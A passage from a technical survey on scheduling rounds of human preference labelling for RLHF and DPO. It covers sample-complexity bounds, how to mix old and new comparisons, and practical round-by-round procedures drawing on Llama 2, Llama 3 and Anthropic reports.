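labels. The proof for numerical ratings uses many prompts with two responses each, one of which has a reward higher by c. What the learner finds out about one prompt says nothing about the others, and each prompt takes about 1/c² ratings to settle. When c is below β, a policy that can't tell which response is better has a gap of order c²/β. Setting this equal to ε gives 1/c² = 1/(βε) up to a constant. When c is above β, the gap is of order c, and the number of ratings is of order 1/ε².

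This lower bound also applies to algorithms that update after every label. Once ε is below β, more rounds cannot reduce the number of labels needed in the second stage by more than a factor of e^R, up to logarithmic factors. They might still reduce the number needed in the first stage, because the lower bound does not show that D²/β² labels are necessary. Ji and colleagues' comparison of known results lists the two-stage method among those without a tight lower bound.

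The simulations are small, with five possible responses to each prompt, which is a random vector of length 1 in ten dimensions. Each response has a hidden vector of length 5, and its reward is the inner product of that vector with the prompt. The reference policy chooses uniformly. Splitting the labels equally between the two stages gave a much smaller final gap than collecting the same number from the reference policy alone. The number of labels needed also depended strongly on β. The uniform reference policy already covers all five responses well, so rare responses can't explain the two-stage improvement. Part of it may come from the wide reward range, which makes many random pairs one-sided, whereas two responses from the fitted policy tend to be closer in quality.

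### How each batch improves the next

A first stage large enough to bring the reward error below β everywhere may require too much data. The developer can instead collect data in several smaller steps, each from a somewhat better policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They write each policy as the reference policy multiplied by exp(w·φ) and renormalised, where φ is the feature vector. The best policy has w⋆ = θ/β, so w⋆ can be long even when the reward is modest. Let ρ bound the length of w⋆. If θ has length at most 1 and β = 0.1, then ρ = 10.

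Coverage now depends on how far the sampling policy is from the best one. A sampling policy's coverage factor is the most times larger, in any direction, that the feature covariance is under the best policy than under the sampling policy. Let F(s) be the largest coverage factor of any policy whose w lies within distance s of w⋆. F(0) is 1, and F(s) is at most e^(2s). This bound is about 1.2 at distance 0.1, 7.4 at distance 1, and 403 at distance 3.

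An offline learner is stuck with the factor it starts with. Kim and colleagues prove this for one prompt with d possible responses and n pairs drawn from the reference policy. In the worst case, any method that learns from such pairs produces a policy whose KL divergence from the best one is at least of order

min(F(ρ)/n, 1/d²).

F(ρ) is of order e^ρ in this construction. The divergence still shrinks like 1/n, as in the offline bound by Wu, Thareja and colleagues, but poor coverage multiplies the number of labels needed to reach any target. If an important response appears once in 400 samples, only about one pair in 200 contains it, and this rate stays the same throughout labelling. Coverage of the best policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning with a KL penalty, according to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026).

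The online algorithm is ordinary DPO in rounds. In each round, the developer samples both responses to m prompts from the current policy, collects the labels and runs DPO on that batch alone, always with the original reference policy in the loss. If w is within distance s of w⋆ before a round, then with high probability its squared distance afterwards is at most

a × F(s)/m,

where a depends on the features, β and logarithmic terms. A shorter distance gives better coverage, and better coverage gives a shorter distance after the next batch.

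For an illustration, take ρ = 3, a = 9 and the largest possible factor, F(s) = e^(2s), with 1,614 labels per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

Four rounds take about 6,500 labels. By the same formula, a single round from the reference policy would need about 528,000 to get equally close. After the fourth round, better coverage adds little, and only larger batches help.

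The first round needs enough labels to reduce the distance, though. With 300 labels per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.5 after the first round, which is more than the initial 3, so nothing guarantees that the second batch will be better than the first. In this example the guarantee needs more than 403 labels per round. In general, the threshold is proportional to F(ρ), times factors for the dimension and the features. Kim and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, the squared distance after B equal rounds is at most the larger of a term of order ρ²/m and a term that shrinks by a constant factor with every round.

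These results assume Bradley–Terry labels, fixed linear features and a policy class that contains the best policy. They also assume that the best policy's own responses vary in every feature direction, and that F grows regularly with distance. The printed constants are far too large for planning. With ten features, βρ = 1 and the most favourable spread of features, the threshold is over 280,000 times F(ρ), before logarithmic factors. The threshold is therefore mainly useful as a warning that several tiny rounds can be worse than one or two substantial ones.

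Unequal batches are better than equal ones for reducing the final gap. A round needs many labels when the current policy is far from the best one, because coverage is poor, and when it is very close, because the remaining error is small. In between, a small batch is enough. In the example, three rounds of 1,614, 723 and 3,560 labels reach the same distance as the four equal rounds, with about 560 fewer labels. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for cases where F grows faster than the square of the distance. The batches can then shrink geometrically for about log ρ rounds before a large final one, and the number of rounds no longer depends on the target.

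A developer who already has a good reward model can also run this loop between purchases of labels. Kim and colleagues analyse rounds in which the model learns from numerical score differences instead of preferences. Scores have no labelling noise, so the error shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. But it can't fall below the reward model's error, which only new human labels can correct.

### Where the target enters the number of labels

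In their introduction, Kim and colleagues give the total for the online algorithm as of order F(ρ) × log(1/ε). If ε here means the final gap, this would contradict Zhao and colleagues' lower bound of 1/(βε). For a fixed β, lowering the target gap from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises that bound a hundredfold but only doubles log(1/ε).

The full result resolves the conflict. It measures the error as the distance between the learned w and w⋆. Call the target for this distance ε_w. When βρ is about 1, reaching it takes, up to logarithmic factors,

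m = max(ρ²/ε_w², F(ρ)) labels per round, for about log(ρ/ε_w) rounds.

The total is of order max(ρ²/ε_w², F(ρ) × log(ρ/ε_w)). The introduction omits the first term, which is larger when the target is strict enough.

The KL divergence from the best policy is at most ε_w², so the final gap is at most βε_w². A target gap of ε therefore corresponds to ε_w = √(ε/β). Substituting this and ρ = 1/β into ρ²/ε_w² gives 1/(βε), the same dependence as in the lower bound. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ε_w is about 0.32 and the first term is 1,000.

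The number of rounds is still logarithmic and becomes ½ log(1/(βε)), or about 3.5 in this example. The logarithm also multiplies F(ρ), whereas the offline bound multiplies F(ρ) by 1/ε_w². Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation. It applies to the overhead from poor coverage but not to the total number of labels, since both methods still need on the order of 1/(βε) labels for a small gap.

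### A designed sampler that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues also remove the coverage factor, by choosing some of the pairs before training begins. They use a G-optimal design, a classical way to choose experiments so that the largest uncertainty about any prediction is as small as possible. The construction has two steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response, measured relative to the average response. The square of that uncertainty can always be brought down to d.
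2. Choose how often to use each prompt, so that the squared uncertainty is at most d² over all prompts and responses.

Each round then takes half its data from this design and half from the current policy on ordinary prompts. In the first round, the current policy is the reference policy. The designed half ensures that the first fitted policy covers the best one well. The half that this policy generates in the second round reduces the error on the responses that matter. Because the design never changes, people can label the designed half of both rounds in advance, as a static dataset.

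Each round needs on the order of dρ²/ε_V² labels, up to logarithmic factors, where ε_V is the error in w averaged over the best policy's responses. The gap ε is therefore about βε_V²/2 when the error is small. With ρ = 1/β, each round needs about d/(βε) labels, with no coverage coefficient.

The theorem requires ε_V to be at most of order 1/d, so even the smallest rounds need on the order of d³/β² labels. With β = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, that is 100,000 labels for ten features and 100 million for 100 features. The design also requires a list of every possible response to every prompt. For a language model, a developer could at most apply it to a pool of responses that a model has already written, and the guarantee would then cover only policies that choose from that pool.

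### Two rounds, log N rounds or d log d rounds

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of a wide reward range.

| Method | Rounds | Aim | Labels in total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 | Final gap | d × max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) | The reference policy covers all reward differences |
| Designed sampler (Kim and colleagues) | 2 | Final gap | d/(βε) | A list of all responses; ε at most about β/d² |
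| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | ½ log(1/(βε)) | Final gap | max(1/(βε), F(ρ)), times factors for the features | Every batch is above the threshold |
| Doubling (a calculation) | log₂ N | Regret | Any N | The gap is C/n throughout |
| Option II (Xiong and colleagues) | About d log d | Final gap | d²/ε² | An exact search for uncertain policies |

Option II needs the most rounds because it assumes nothing about how well the reference policy covers good responses, and its analysis doesn't use the faster rate. The two-round methods get their coverage from the reference policy or from the design. If good responses make up one in 10,000 samples and similar responses share no features with them, D² is about 10,000. At β = 0.1 and d = 10, the first stage of two-stage sampling would take ten million labels. A developer would therefore do better to find or write good responses by other means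 before buying comparisons.

If the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often and paid labellers do the comparing, the theory gives little reason to plan more than two or three rounds. If the labels come from users who are affected by the answers, doubling the total number of labels each round is the better plan. With 52,000 labels, the rounds would be 1,000, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000. By the same calculation, the six rounds after the first incur 5.6C of regret, against 4.0C for continuous updating. The last round supplies 38% of all the labels, from a policy trained on the other 32,000, so this schedule should give a small final gap as well.

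## Weighting old comparisons against new ones

After each round, the developer decides how much of the static dataset to keep in the training mix. Dropping old comparisons wastes labels the developer already has, but keeping too many ties the policy to old responses. If the developer pools all 25,000 static comparisons with a first round of 1,000 new ones, 96% of the mix is old. After all 52,000 new labels are added, 32% is still old.

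Pooling old and new comparisons is correct if the reward is fixed and linear. Practice in other kinds of reinforcement learning varies. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common rules, which are to put everything in one pool or to draw a fixed share of each training batch, often half, from the old data. *ROAD* (2026) cites a robotics system that gradually raised the share of new data from 1% to 50%, and argues that a ratio that adapts to the task is better than any preset one.

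### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, replace the ratio with a fixed number of old comparisons, γ, in every update. The method repeats these steps for each new label:

1. Draw a prompt, and sample one response from the current policy and one from a second policy.
2. Have a person compare them, and add the result to the new comparisons.
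3. Draw γ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the static dataset.
4. Sample responses from the second policy, as many as there are comparisons in the mix.
5. Retrain the policy by minimising the DPO loss on all the new comparisons and the γ old ones, plus α times the sum of the log-probabilities of the responses from step 4.
6. Update the second policy, for example to a uniform mixture of all the policies so far.

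The α term encourages exploration by lowering the probability of responses that the second policy already gives. With γ = 0, the method does not use the static dataset. With γ = 1,000, old comparisons make up half the mix after 1,000 new labels and 2% after 52,000.

Theorem 1 assumes Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and R, and a policy class that contains the best policy. It also assumes that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V/β for any policy in the class. With a suitable α and probability at least 1 − δ, the best of the N policies has a gap of at most a constant times

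(V + R) × e^(2R) × √((1 + γ/N) × E × log(MN/δ) × log N / N).

M is the number of policies in the class. The exploration coefficient E measures how often the learner can still encounter pairs of responses that its data provide little information about. Old comparisons reduce E because they make some of those pairs predictable in advance. Unlike Xiong and colleagues' Option I, the method doesn't require the static dataset to cover the best policy.

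For a linear reward, Bose and colleagues count the directions in feature space that the old data leave nearly unexplored. They call this number d_hyb, and with γ of order N they give a bound of order

R × e^(2R) × √(d × d_hyb / N).

Suppose a reward has 100 features and the static dataset covers 90 of the 100 directions. Then d × d_hyb falls from 10,000 to 1,000, which lowers the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the dataset covers nothing useful, d_hyb = d and the bound is the same as for online learning.

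### How many new labels the old ones replace

The printed proof does not support a gain that large. It bounds E by summing 2 log(1 + 4N/(γλ_i)) over the d directions, where λ_i is roughly how much an average old comparison reveals about direction i. It then drops the covered directions from the sum. But when γ = N, each direction contributes 2 log(1 + 4/λ_i), which is never negligible. If the features have length at most 1, the λ_i for 90 covered directions average at most about 0.044, so those directions contribute at least 9 each on average.

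With N = 52,000 and V = 1, each uncovered direction contributes about 24. The total is about 1,060 with the old data and 2,450 without it. The factor 1 + γ/N doubles the 1,060, so the bound on the gap falls by only 7%. The best choice of γ, about 0.15N, lowers the bound by 19%.

A second problem is that the proof counts every draw from the static dataset as a new comparison, although drawing the same comparison twice adds no information. With γ = 52,000 and 25,000 static comparisons, each static comparison would count about twice. The developer should keep γ at or below n_off.

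The idea behind d_hyb is still sound when the target is modest. Suppose settling a direction means reducing its uncertainty u to 0.1, which takes about 100 comparisons with a feature difference of length 1. Starting from nothing, 100 directions take 10,000 labels. If 9,000 old comparisons have already settled 90 directions, only 1,000 new labels are needed, the tenfold saving that corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in the gap. A target of 0.05 takes 400 comparisons per direction, or 40,000 from nothing and 31,000 with the old data. The saving is 9,000 labels both times, because in this model each old comparison replaces at most one new one. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) similarly argues that an earlier method, which starts a linear bandit from old data, gains only a marginal advantage because the data improve only a logarithmic factor in its regret bound.

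Bose and colleagues also claim that hybrid learning beats the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning. Both bounds are of order √(d²/n) for n comparisons, so for every algorithm there is some problem on which the gap is at least that large. The hybrid bound is smaller only when the dataset is helpful. But an offline learner with a helpful dataset can also beat the offline worst case, and an online learner can beat the online worst case on an easy problem. A fair test would compare all three on the same set of problems.

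The factor e^(2R) weakens the claim further, because neither lower bound contains it. At R = 1 it is 7.4, already more than the factor of 3.2 gained from the old data. The proofs of the lower bounds also assume linear bandits without a KL penalty. With a fixed penalty, the gap eventually shrinks like 1/N, so methods that use no old data can also beat the 1/√N rate.

The experiment is more encouraging than the theory. Bose and colleagues simulate a choice among 500 responses, with a reward that is linear in 100 features from a fixed random network. The static dataset has 500 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and γ is also 500. Offline methods do poorly on this dataset. Hybrid Preference Optimization reaches a smaller gap than online DPO and an optimistic variant of it, even when the 500 old comparisons count towards its total. Its regret also grows much more slowly.

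None of the online methods received the old data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exploration term adds anything to ordinary DPO on pooled comparisons. It also includes results for only one value of γ, which provides little evidence about how to weight the data. The old labels follow exactly the same reward as the new ones, and the old responses come from the policy that training starts from, but real datasets rarely meet either condition.

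### Mixing ratios with language models

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, directly test the ratio of old to new comparisons. They train two 8-billion-parameter models with one pass of DPO on old comparisons from a public dataset, comparisons between the starting model's own responses, or an equal mix of the two, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. For UltraFeedback, a reward model labels all the comparisons.

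The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. It includes a method by Song, Swamy and colleagues that is also called Hybrid Preference Optimization.

| Training data | Tulu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons only | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The starting model's responses only | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Old comparisons, with the method of Song and colleagues | 18.1% | 27.9% |
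| Equal mix | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The 2024 method of Song, Swamy and colleagues runs DPO on a static dataset and samples new responses only to estimate the KL penalty. Nobody labels those responses, so the method is a form of offline learning and has little in common with that of Bose and colleagues, despite the similar name.

For both Tulu and Llama, an equal mix of old and new comparisons beat the other ratios that Li and Khashabi tried. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 points over using a single source, but that figure matches the results for Tulu alone, and the average for Llama is about 3 points. The starting model's own responses helped more with maths and coding, by 6 to 7 points for Llama, while the old ones were about 3 points better for creative writing and recommendations.

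The old responses may have helped because they were good. Many came from stronger models, and the equal mix had a much higher average reward than a set of varied responses from the Llama model alone. Results improved further when Li and Khashabi kept only the 40% of old pairs with the highest total reward and combined them with an equal number of new pairs.

These tests hold the total number of comparisons fixed, as if old and new ones cost the same. But a developer who already has 25,000 old comparisons and has just bought 1,000 new ones would have to leave out 24,000 old ones, or give each new one 25 times the weight of an old one, to get an equal mix.

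Another option is to mix old and new responses within a pair. *AIR* (2025) compares several ways of forming four pairs per prompt. Pairing one response from the starting model with each of four responses from other models scored 1.4 points higher on average than using only other models' responses, and 2.6 points higher than using only the starting model's. This requires new labels, but it compares the model's responses directly with ones it might learn from.

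### Starting new responses from old ones

Old responses can also help a model reach good answers that it would rarely write unaided. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called dataset reset, in which the developer first fits a reward model to the static comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the policy then continues an old response from a randomly chosen point instead of always starting at the prompt. The reward model scores the result, and ordinary PPO updates the policy.

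Suppose the model has a 1% chance of writing the first half of a certain good answer and a 1% chance of completing it from there. It writes the whole answer once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 100 if it starts from the first half. PPO can then train the model to finish such answers, and resets to earlier points train it to begin them.

Chang and colleagues prove that, without pessimism, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the old data cover. The number of labels grows as 1/ε² times a coverage coefficient. That coefficient depends on every policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, and the allowed divergence grows as 1/ε³. For a small ε, this includes almost any policy, so the guarantee can require far more labels than the 1/ε² factor alone would.

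In the main experiment, models with 2.8 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and resets used summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human one 70.2% of the time with dataset reset, 62.3% with PPO and 52.6% with DPO. The KL divergence from the starting model was nearly the same for dataset reset and PPO. In a single run of each setting, the win rate was 60.7% with no resets, 66.5% when half of the responses started from resets and 68.5% when all of them did. It was lower at three quarters than at half, but each figure comes from about 600 comparisons, so a two-point difference could be chance.

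Dataset reset uses no new human labels. It changes which responses the policy trains on, but any error in the old labels still affects the policy through the reward model.

### Modelling the people who gave the old labels

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, estimate how far to trust the old labels. Their method, warmPref-PS, models a labeller with two numbers. Deliberateness, b, is how consistently the labeller chooses the response they think is better. The labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(b × d), where d is their own reward for y₁ minus their own reward for y₂. When b = 0, they guess at random. Knowledgeability, k, is how close the labeller's own reward is to the true reward. Each weight in the labeller's reward differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/k.

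The method combines three losses: one for the new data, one for the old comparisons under the labeller's personal reward, and a penalty of k²/2 times the squared distance between the weights of the personal and true rewards. The larger k is, the closer the two rewards must be. At each step, the learner adds random noise to the losses, fits the weights and picks the best option under them. This approximates posterior sampling, which explores where the data leave the reward uncertain because it acts on one plausible reward at a time.

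Under the model, an old dataset is worth only a limited number of new comparisons, however large it is. Suppose k = 10, b = 1 and all comparisons have the same feature difference of length 1. The old labels estimate the labeller's personal reward difference with a variance of about 4/n_off, and the labeller's own error adds 1/k² = 0.01. A set of 100 old comparisons is then worth about 80 new ones, a set of 10,000 is worth only about 385, and no set is worth more than 400. Each old comparison should therefore get less weight as the old dataset grows. Halving b makes each comparison about a quarter as informative.

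The regret bound depends on a set of candidate options: those that have won at least one old comparison or never appeared in one. Let q bound the set's expected size and p the chance that it omits the best of the K options. The regret is at most

√(N × q × (ln q + p × ln(K/p))) + 2√(2 ln K) × N × p.

With a very large dataset from nearly perfect labellers, q approaches 1 and p approaches 1/N, so the regret grows only like √(log N). But the formula for q is loose. With the experiments' main settings (K = 10, b = 10 and N = 100), it gives q = 10, which rules out nothing.

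The simulations, which use four features and, by default, 20 old comparisons, show a benefit anyway. Even five old comparisons from a mediocre labeller (b = 5) reduced regret by 25 to 50%. The method still beat its baselines when the learner used the wrong b or k, or estimated b from the data.

In these simulations, new feedback is a numerical score, as from a reward model or a single user, rather than a comparison. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents a successor that learns from comparisons between trajectories. For a developer with several old datasets, the most useful feature may be that each group of labellers can have its own b and k.

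### When old labels no longer fit

New labellers or guidelines can change which response is preferred, so an old label can be wrong by current standards. Pairs from older, weaker models are less relevant even when their labels are right. If both responses contain mistakes that the current model never makes, the label doesn't help choose between two good answers.

Suppose the old labellers rated a style 0.3 higher, relative to the reference policy's responses, than the current labellers do. If the old and new pairs are otherwise alike, the fitted reward for that style is roughly a weighted average of the two groups' ratings. The table shows how much of the 0.3 difference remains in the estimate under four mixing rules, each starting with 25,000 old comparisons.

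| Mixing rule | After 1,000 new labels | After 10,000 | After 52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Half old, half new | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 old comparisons per update | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| New comparisons only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A permanent half-and-half mix of old and new comparisons never eliminates the old data's error. Dropping the old data at once is also a mistake, because new labels are scarce at first. If one comparison in 100 bears on this style, the first 1,000 new labels include ten relevant ones, and an estimate from those ten alone has a typical error of 0.63, compared with 0.31 from pooling all the data, despite the bias. The new comparisons alone become more accurate than the pooled estimate after about 5,400 new labels. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) uses a similar progression for numerical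 rewards, relying on the old data in early rounds and exploring more when the horizon is longer.

Knowing the overall size of the mismatch is not enough to set the weight. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a learner that knows the old reward exactly can have regret of order min(ρN, √(dN)), where ρ bounds the distance between the old and new reward weights and √(dN) is the usual rate without old data. With d = 10 and N = 52,000, old data are sure to help only if ρ is below about 0.014. This threshold is so low because the mismatch might lie in the direction that decides between the best options.

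A developer often knows which standards have changed. If the new guidelines penalise length but leave the standard for factual accuracy alone, old comparisons remain reliable about accuracy. Han and colleagues give each direction its own limit on the mismatch between old and new data. Their algorithm computes two upper bounds for every option, one from new data alone and one from pooled data with the mismatch limit added, and uses the lower one. If the limits are valid, its worst-case regret guarantee matches that of a standard method that uses no old data. The results concern numerical rewards, but a developer can keep a similar fallback by always training a second reward model on new comparisons only.

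A mismatch between old and new data can even help. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) includes a case in which the old data overrate the best option and underrate the others, which makes the best one easier to find. The developer therefore needs to measure how old data affect current decisions, and can do so with a held-out set of fresh comparisons.

The developer sets aside, say, 1,000 comparisons from the latest round and keeps their prompts out of training. They then fit one reward model to the new data, one to the pooled data and perhaps one with the old data at reduced weight, and count how often each predicts the held-out labels. Any difference between two models' scores comes from the comparisons on which they disagree. If the new-only and pooled models disagree on 100 comparisons and the new-only model is right on 60, a split at least that uneven would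 occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Held-out comparisons from the static dataset can't replace the fresh ones, because they come from the same labellers and responses as the rest of that dataset.

If the old data make the model worse, relabelling about 400 old pairs under the current guidelines helps to find the cause. If current labellers agree with one another 75% of the time, for example, but with the old labels only 60% of the time, the standard has changed, and the developer should relabel or drop the old pairs. If they agree with the old labels about as often as with one another, the problem is more likely to be the old responses, and filtering out the weakest pairs may be enough. The developer should also split the held-out results by type of prompt, since old data can make the model better at creative writing and worse at coding without changing the average.

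## Planning and running the rounds with a language model

Whatever weight the old comparisons get, each round with a language model follows the same steps:

1. Choose m prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt.
3. Have people label the pairs, and set some of the new comparisons aside for testing.
4. Refit the reward model.
5. Update the policy.
6. Test the new policy against the previous one.
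7. Decide whether to buy another batch.

In the batched setting of *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), the policies that write the responses stay fixed until people have labelled the whole batch. A developer who trains with DPO can skip step 4, but a separate reward model still helps choose pairs and spot problems.

### Choosing prompts and forming pairs

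The theorems that justify using very few rounds assume that every prompt comes from one fixed distribution. When Meta trained Llama 2, the distribution changed between rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that labellers wrote the prompts themselves, starting with simple ones and moving to harder ones as the model improved. Harder prompts expose mistakes that an improved model still makes, but they also make rounds difficult to compare, because a drop in the reward model's accuracy may be due to the prompts. To make rounds comparable, a developer can draw a tenth of each batch from a fixed pool of prompts and use only that tenth for the comparison.

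The simplest way to form a pair is to sample twice from the current policy. This works less well over time, because RLHF narrows the range of a model's responses and the two samples become more alike. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic dealt with this by sampling from several snapshots of the model, taken from different points in training and different rounds. The labels then also show which snapshot people prefer.

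Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, also adds variety. The best temperature changes as training proceeds, so the developer should readjust it each round. When Meta drew 10 to 100 responses from a Llama 2 model that had been through RLHF, the best response scored highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, however, that high temperatures made answers to non-English prompts more creative but also more likely to switch languages for no reason. For these prompts, Meta drew the temperature at random from 0.2 to 1 in early rounds and fixed it at 0.6 in the last round.

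Best-of-n sampling can supply both responses. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. They ranked the responses with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and dropped the pair if the two were identical. In their experiments the reward model also supplied the labels. Human labellers would get the chance to mark down any kind of response the reward model overrates, because that kind will often rank first.

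There is some evidence that pairs with a large difference in quality make good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt and used an ensemble to predict each answer's reward and uncertainty. It then chose one pair for a language model to judge, and refitted the reward model after each batch. One rule, which chose the pair whose difference in reward could plausibly be largest, did better than choosing pairs at random or choosing the most uncertain pair. Datasets built this way matched or beat standard ones with as little as a sixth of the labels.

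This result can hold even though labels carry the most information when two responses are equally good. Information there means how precisely the labels determine the reward, whereas Melikidze and colleagues measured how well models performed after training on the data, and a pair with a clear winner is a cleaner training example. The responses they used also came from a fixed pool of other models, so the result is weaker evidence about pairs from a policy that changes every round.

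### Refitting the reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways to choose the reward model's training data in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of PPO on a language model with 410 million parameters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and a much larger "gold" reward model labelled them in place of humans. Training on all the comparisons so far gave the highest gold scores from the second round onwards. Training on a batch-sized sample from all rounds did slightly better than training on the newest batch alone.

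Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the reward model trained on all the comparisons had four times as much. The experiment shows that a developer should keep old comparisons, but it does not show that they are as useful as new ones.

A developer who can no longer use old comparisons, perhaps because a licence has run out, may still have the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining the reward models from all rounds: averaging their scores, averaging their weights, and taking the lowest score any of them gave. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the two averaging methods did no better overall than the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, taking the lowest score gave results close to those from training on all the data.

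The policy can be trained on a different selection of the data from the reward model. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all available comparisons but ran DPO only on the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to recognise bad responses of every kind, whereas DPO gains little from lowering the probability of responses that the policy no longer gives. Dong and colleagues, however, ran DPO on all their data.

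Meta had trouble with an earlier form of the newest-only approach. For most of the Llama 2 project, it trained the policy by rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning on best-of-n responses. The third version of the policy learned only from the second version's responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions, though *Llama 2* gives no figures.

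### Where to start training, and what to penalise

In step 5, it is easy to confuse the choice of starting weights with the choice of reference policy for the KL penalty. If the reference policy stays the same, the best policy is the same wherever training starts, so the starting weights affect only how long training takes and whether it gets stuck.

Moving the reference policy changes the objective itself. Suppose that in each round the developer finds the exact optimum with the previous round's policy as the reference. After B rounds, with reward estimates r̂₁ to r̂_B, the result is

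π_B(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r̂₁(x, y) + … + r̂_B(x, y))/β).

If the estimates all agree, a fixed reference would give the same policy with β/B in place of β. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the good response 10% of the time, and the best policy at β = 1 gives it 23% of the time. With a moving reference, the share rises to 45% after two rounds and 94% after five.

The formula also shows that early mistakes stay in the policy when the reference moves each round. Suppose the first reward model overrates a style by 0.3 and all later ones are right. At β = 0.1, the odds of that style remain about 20 times (e³) too high after every later round. With a fixed reference, the mistake disappears as soon as the reward model is corrected. A developer who still wants to move the reference should at least multiply β by the planned number of rounds.

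Anthropic and Meta restarted from the same initial model each round. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, keeping the original reference model and β = 0.1. They saw no loss of performance and halved the training time.

Wolf and colleagues got the worst results when they continued from the last policy. In those runs the policy over-optimised in the second round, scoring well on the reward model without being better, and it never recovered. Restarting was the most robust choice, and starting from a mixture of old and new weights fell in between. The two findings are probably compatible. Wolf and colleagues measured the penalty from each round's new starting point when they used mixtures, and apparently also when they continued from the last policy. Their β was also only 0.0001, so the penalty constrained the policy very little.

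The sensible default is to keep the original reference policy throughout. The developer can continue training from the last policy to save time, but should restart from the reference policy if that last policy has over-optimised.

### Testing the new policy

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of Llama 2 data to test its reward models. That was 18% of the first batch and 0.4% of the last. To check that a new policy was no worse than the old one, Meta had both write responses for the next batch, so annotators compared the two policies as part of their normal labeling. If a tenth of the pairs in a batch of 12,300 contain one response from each policy, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

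Small improvements are hard to detect. If the new policy's responses earn 0.1 more reward on every prompt, people will prefer them 52.5% of the time. It takes about 1,500 comparisons just to bring the margin of error down to 2.5 points.

A reward model is unreliable for evaluating the policy it was used to train. Meta used its own reward models to compare versions of Llama 2 quickly, then had people evaluate the major ones. When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT, its reward models gave Llama 2 a larger advantage than GPT-4 did as the evaluator.

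Before buying another batch, the developer should check whether more labels still help the reward model. One way is to fit it to half the data and then to all of it, and compare accuracy on the held-out pairs. For Llama 2, accuracy was still rising after more than a million new comparisons. If accuracy has levelled off and the new policy does not clearly beat the last one, another batch of the same kind would probably waste money.

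### What developers have reported

Anthropic collected its early data in three stages. It first collected 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness from models that had not yet been through RLHF. It then used best-of-n sampling, most often with n = 16, to collect 52,000 more for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. Finally, it collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from RLHF models, which it updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each week added, on average, less than 5% to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first two stages, so the schedule was close to continuous updating in terms of growth per round.

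Meta worked on a larger scale for Llama 2, starting with roughly 1.5 million existing comparisons. More than a million of these came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and compared text that people had written. Meta then collected 14 weekly batches of its own, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and trained five successive RLHF versions from them. Each of the last five batches still increased the number of comparisons Meta had collected itself by 21 to 27%. The batches grew because Meta hired more labellers and they became faster, but the resulting schedule resembles the growing ones that theory recommends.

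For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, each with new preference labels. Meta trained separate models for code and for languages other than English, and used the multilingual one to collect labels until the main model finished pre-training.

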